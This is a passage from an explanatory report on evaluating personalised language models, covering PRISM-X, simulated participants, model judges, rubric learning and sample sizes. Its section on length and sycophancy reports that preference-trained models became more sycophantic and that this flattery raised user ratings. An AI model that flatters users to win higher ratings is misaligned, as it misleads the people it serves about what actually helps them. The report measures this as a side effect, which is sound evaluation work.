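Answer length explains much of the difference between the models in the table. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being a participant's first choice. The trained models' answers were about 49 characters longer than the base model's, which would multiply their odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.46 for the personalised model and 1.31 for the pooled one. The prompted model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would multiply its odds by 0.82. The actual factor was 0.80, so the shorter answers could account for nearly all of the prompted model's lower odds.

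After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model still beat the base model, and its advantage shrank less than the pooled model's. They conclude that personalisation has benefits beyond longer answers. But this comparison is with the base model, so the remaining advantage could include other effects of preference training. The pooled and personalised models wrote answers of about the same length, so length does not explain the small gap between them.

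The trained models were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a 1-to-10 scale graded by GPT-5.4. They behaved more like a friend, by 0.63 points, and gave more specific answers, by 0.46. At equal length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher. The rise of 0.50 would therefore correspond to about 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the whole margin between the personalised and pooled models. Real users are the right judges of what they like, but a high rating does not show that an answer was good for them, so evaluators should measure sycophancy separately, as a side effect.

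Participants also picked the opening answer that felt most personalised, and their choices ranked the models in the same order. The pooled model, which had no information about the individual, beat the prompted model, whose prompt described them. In 79.4% of trials, the answer that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite, so asking users whether an answer feels personal seems to measure largely whether they like it.

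### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and the person's own statements about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same subjects before ranking them.

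Both versions recovered the overall order of the models well. The researchers estimated each model's strength from the real rankings and again from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own, though this is not a demanding test with only four models. The version that read the real conversations also wrongly ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, and that comparison matters most for personalisation.

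To measure how well the simulation matched individuals, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / total pairs

Suppose Chloe ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and a simulator playing her ranks them B, A, D, C. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs (A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D) and disagree on the other two (A versus B and C versus D). Kendall's τ is therefore (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and random ones average 0.

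The table includes an estimate for a simulator that has no information about individual participants and always gives the population's ranking. The estimate is based on how often participants ranked each model first, and assumes that the same model strengths also determine the lower places.

| Ranking compared with the participant's | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 25% |
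| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The population's ranking, for everyone (estimate) | about 0.22 | about 33% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Neither simulation beat the fixed ranking's estimated τ. Reading the real conversations did help GPT-4o identify favourites, but the transcripts may have shown which conversation went well rather than what the participant liked. A test of personalisation needs these individual figures because the fixed ranking reproduces the overall order perfectly even though it assigns Asha, Ben and Chloe the same preferences.

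The simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. It tended to raise generic policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, Israel–Palestine and recent news. Its messages were more polished and much more agreeable than theirs.

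These habits changed the behaviour of the models under test, whose answers were 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated participants than with real ones. In conversations with real people, a more sycophantic message from either side predicted a more sycophantic reply, whereas with simulated participants it predicted a less sycophantic one. An evaluator relying on simulated participants could therefore miss a side effect that grows over a conversation. GPT-4o with a persona in its prompt is a simple simulator, and newer methods may do better, but their developers would have to show that improvement on individual choices.

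### Agreement with someone who reads the profile

Model judges are most reliable when the right answer is written down. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone-operating agents 130 incomplete requests from an invented user, such as booking a table at the user's usual restaurant. For that request, written criteria specify the correct restaurant, time and party size. On 100 sampled runs, the model judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria and on 97.0% of decisions about whether the whole task succeeded.

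Agreement figures need a correction for chance, which Cohen's κ provides:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 97% of tasks and would agree on 50% by chance, κ = (0.97 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.94, the value Ning and colleagues report. If they would agree on 90% by chance, κ would be only 0.70.

Agreement was also high in a test that depended more on taste. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) paired real users' requests from URS Bench with profiles drawn from other people's social media posts. Nine graduate students read a profile and chose the answer that was more personalised and useful for that person. The model judge agreed with their majority choice 90.14% of the time over 419 judgements (κ = 0.80).

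The 90% is a fair measure of how well the judge reproduces a careful reader's opinion. It does not measure satisfaction, because the person in the profile never asked the question or saw the answers. Suppose a reader of Asha's profile correctly predicts her choice between two answers 70% of the time, and a model judge agrees with the reader 90% of the time. The judge's accuracy for Asha could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on which of them is right when they disagree, and narrowing that range would require asking Asha herself.

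Agreement can also fall when the prompts are personalised. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try out models on their own tasks. They rewrote coding problems to suit invented users, such as a beginner, and had model judges choose between two models from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original problems and 77% of the rewritten ones.

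Six graduate students checked the judges. On 24 comparisons with original prompts, the students and judges agreed 89% of the time, although the researchers had kept only comparisons on which at least two judges agreed. Agreement was low on eight comparisons with rewritten prompts. Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive and note that the answers were longer and harder to assess. Eight comparisons are too few to show that the judges fail, since even six agreements out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from 35% to 97%. But people have not confirmed the study's most striking result, the change of winner.

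### Deciding whether a preference applies

A judge that can recognise a preference may still misjudge whether it applies. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 403 invented conversation histories. In one, a user first insists on online-only options and later asks for a hybrid format. Each history comes with one answer that uses the user's information properly and one with a deliberate error. The judge has to classify an answer as using the information correctly, too little or too much.

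Two people checked a sample of 100 histories. They recognised 94.4% of the errors in which an answer neglected a preference that applied, while the best model judge recognised 63.9%. The model judges often noticed a problem but mistook it for the opposite one, labelling 26.6% of these answers as using too much information about the user. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty.

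An evaluator has to report both how many errors a judge recognises and how many correct answers it rejects, because a judge can recognise more errors by objecting to everything. Liu and colleagues count any objection as correct for some errors, such as following an outdated preference, because those answers underuse one fact and overuse another. A judge that labelled every answer "too much" would therefore recognise 67.7% of all errors, more than the 66.5% that Kimi K2.5 recognised, but it would also reject every correct answer, while Kimi K2.5 rejected 24.6% of them.

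*iPrefBench* and *PersEvalBench* both use invented users for whom the researchers decided the right answer. The judge in *iPrefBench* received the researchers' decision as a list of criteria, whereas the judges in *PersEvalBench* had to infer it. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks' results and suggests that evaluators should write the criteria themselves whenever they can.

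### Answers that only look personal

An answer can mention the user without being adapted to them. Adding "As a heating engineer, you'll appreciate this" to a generic explanation of a heat pump doesn't make it more useful to Asha. *APM* (2026) reports that when a language model with no information about the user wrote as if it knew them well, a model judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%. Giving the judge a profile to check against reduced the effect but did not remove it.

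Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that some model judges have the same weakness. They took facts about real users from old chat logs, had five models write answers with and without those facts, and asked three people which answer they preferred. The three rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Every model judge gave the personalised answers higher scores than people did. Several open-weight judges favoured answers that mentioned the user explicitly, while people showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such answers down by 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

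The best model judge had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the human ratings, and reward models trained on those ratings reached about 0.3. The three human raters had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If the judge's figure is a correlation with their average rating, a fourth similar person would be expected to reach about 0.44. The judge is then not far below a human rater, and much of the problem is that the raters disagree. Their disagreement does not explain why every judge gave higher scores than they did.

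The readers were not rating answers to their own questions either. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally judge the answers personalised for them. The profile a judge relies on may also be wrong. When annotators were unsure about a fact extracted from a conversation, the most common reason was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French.

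### Predicting what users themselves will like

Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA and asked real users about it directly. The system infers a profile from papers a scientist selects, suggests ways to tailor a research report to that scientist, and then writes the report. In a first test with synthetic users, model judges who were given a user's profile preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 91% of the time. In a pilot study, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

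In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the system with their own papers and questions during 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated someone's expertise and suggestions that narrowed the report too much.

The researchers then tested whether four model judges could predict this dissatisfaction. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. They gave the judges the material the user had seen, a definition of the fault and six examples. None of the judges did significantly better than always answering "satisfied".

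Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or training might improve these judges. But some of the users' reasons for rejection would still be hard for anyone else to detect. Users turned down some suggestions because they did not trust the system to carry them out, and disliked some profile entries that were accurate but unimportant to them.

The studies look contradictory until they are sorted by whose judgement the model had to match.

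| Study | Standard for the model judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Annotators applying written criteria for an invented user | 97.0% agreement on task success |
| Li and colleagues | Students reading a stranger's profile | 90% agreement |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Students playing an invented user | 89% on original prompts, inconclusive on personalised ones |
| Liu and colleagues | Rules set by the researchers | 63.9% of neglected preferences recognised, against 94.4% for people |
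| Zhang and colleagues | Three people reading facts about a stranger | Correlation of 0.37 at best |
| Balepur and colleagues | The users themselves | No better than always answering "satisfied" |

Only the last row concerns users' own satisfaction. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so we can't conclude from the table that the change of standard caused performance to fall. Still, high agreement with someone who has read the user's profile, which many papers offer as validation, doesn't show that the user would agree.

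### Rubrics learned from a user's writing

Another approach is to give the judge a separate list of criteria for each user. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a model to write such a rubric from texts the user has written. Their method, PARL, works in three steps:

1. The model reads some of the user's earlier texts and proposes criteria, each covering one feature of style, structure or content.
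2. It checks every criterion against those texts and drops any that they do not consistently meet.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards rubrics that score a further text by the user above imitations written by other models.

The main part of the reward compares the user's text with each imitation by computing σ(k(S(user's text) − S(imitation))), where S is a text's average score on the criteria and k controls how sharply the reward responds to a difference. The method multiplies these values over all the imitations. With k = 10, the value is σ(2), or 0.88, if the user's text scores 1.0 and the imitation scores 0.8, and 0.5 if both texts meet the rubric in full. On two of the three tasks, the model trained without this part of the reward learned criteria so loose that nearly every text met them.

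The learned rubrics were good at spotting generic text. For Amazon reviews, one version of PARL produced criteria that the user's own review met in full 93.1% of the time. The best imitation met them all 90.5% of the time, and a review that a model wrote without the user's history did so 27.2% of the time. Across reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines, the user's own text scored 0.3 to 7.8 points higher than the best imitation, depending on the task and the version of the reward. An ordinary model judge that read the same history and gave one overall score was less reliable. It rated some generic Reddit posts above the user's own and hardly distinguished personalised headlines from generic ones.

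A small margin could mean that the rubric is weak or that the imitation is excellent, and a test of authorship cannot distinguish these cases. The test also measures how someone writes rather than what they want to read. For Ben's heat-pump question, an evaluator could instead learn a personal rubric from his choices. The criteria should separate answers he chose from answers he rejected, and the evaluator should test them on choices not used to write the rubric.

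### Where a model may judge

For an evaluation of several fine-grained preferences, the work can be divided as follows:

- A program counts anything it can, such as words or headings.
- A model judge checks written criteria, including the level of technical depth and whether the facts are right. People label a sample of about 200 answers to validate it. If agreement is 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.
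- Simulated users help to find faults before the main test, such as a model that ignores the profile. They do not supply the estimate of the personalisation gain.
- Real users choose between personalised and pooled answers to their own questions, without knowing which is which. Some comparisons should also include an answer tailored to somebody else.

The evaluator should show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, because models can favour an answer for its position. The evaluator should also include some answers that include false claims to know the user, and report how much those claims raise the scores. A judge from a different model family than the systems under test is safer. In the study by Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, the same model generated the training data and judged the answers, though a second judge from another family ranked the systems almost identically.

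A model judge can sometimes make a small human study more precise. Suppose the judge picks the personalised answer in 62% of 5,000 comparisons. In another 500, which users have also judged, it picks the personalised answer in 61% and the users pick it in 54%. The judge's rate is 7 points higher than the users' rate, so the corrected estimate of how often users prefer the personalised answer is 62 − 7 = 55%.

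This correction helps only if the judge and the user agree on more than about 75% of individual comparisons, assuming the choices split about evenly. The 500 human choices alone would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. Correcting the judge's estimate with them lowers the error to about 1.5 points if judge and user agree on 90% of comparisons, but raises it to about 2.7 if they agree on only 65%. The evaluator must measure agreement with the users themselves, not with someone who has read their profiles.

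### How many real users to add

The number of users needed depends on how small a gain the evaluator wants to detect. The table assumes that each user makes ten blind choices between personalised and pooled answers, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between choices by the same user. With the number of users shown, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level.

| True win rate of the personalised model | Users needed |
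|---|---|
| 60% | about 40 |
| 55% | about 150 |
| 53% | about 410 |

The opening choices in PRISM-X suggest a true win rate near 53%. A study with 30 to 50 participants can detect a large gain but would usually miss one this small. To report a result for a minority group, the evaluator needs enough users from that group, which may mean recruiting more of them than a random sample would contain.

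### Reporting the ceiling

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues measured self-consistency by comparing participants' ratings with their rankings in the same trial. This takes little extra effort, but it compares answers to two different kinds of question, and because they were given minutes apart, it does not show whether a preference lasts. Showing users the same pairs again after several days gives a better estimate of the ceiling on agreement, and the evaluator should report the time between the two showings.

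The ceiling should appear as a range, such as the 68% to 80% implied by the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

The score from a constant guess should appear next to that range. If always choosing the more popular answer matches those users 55% of the time and a model judge matches them 58% of the time, the judge gains 3 of a possible 13 to 25 points, or 12% to 23% of the available improvement. That share is more useful than the 58% alone.
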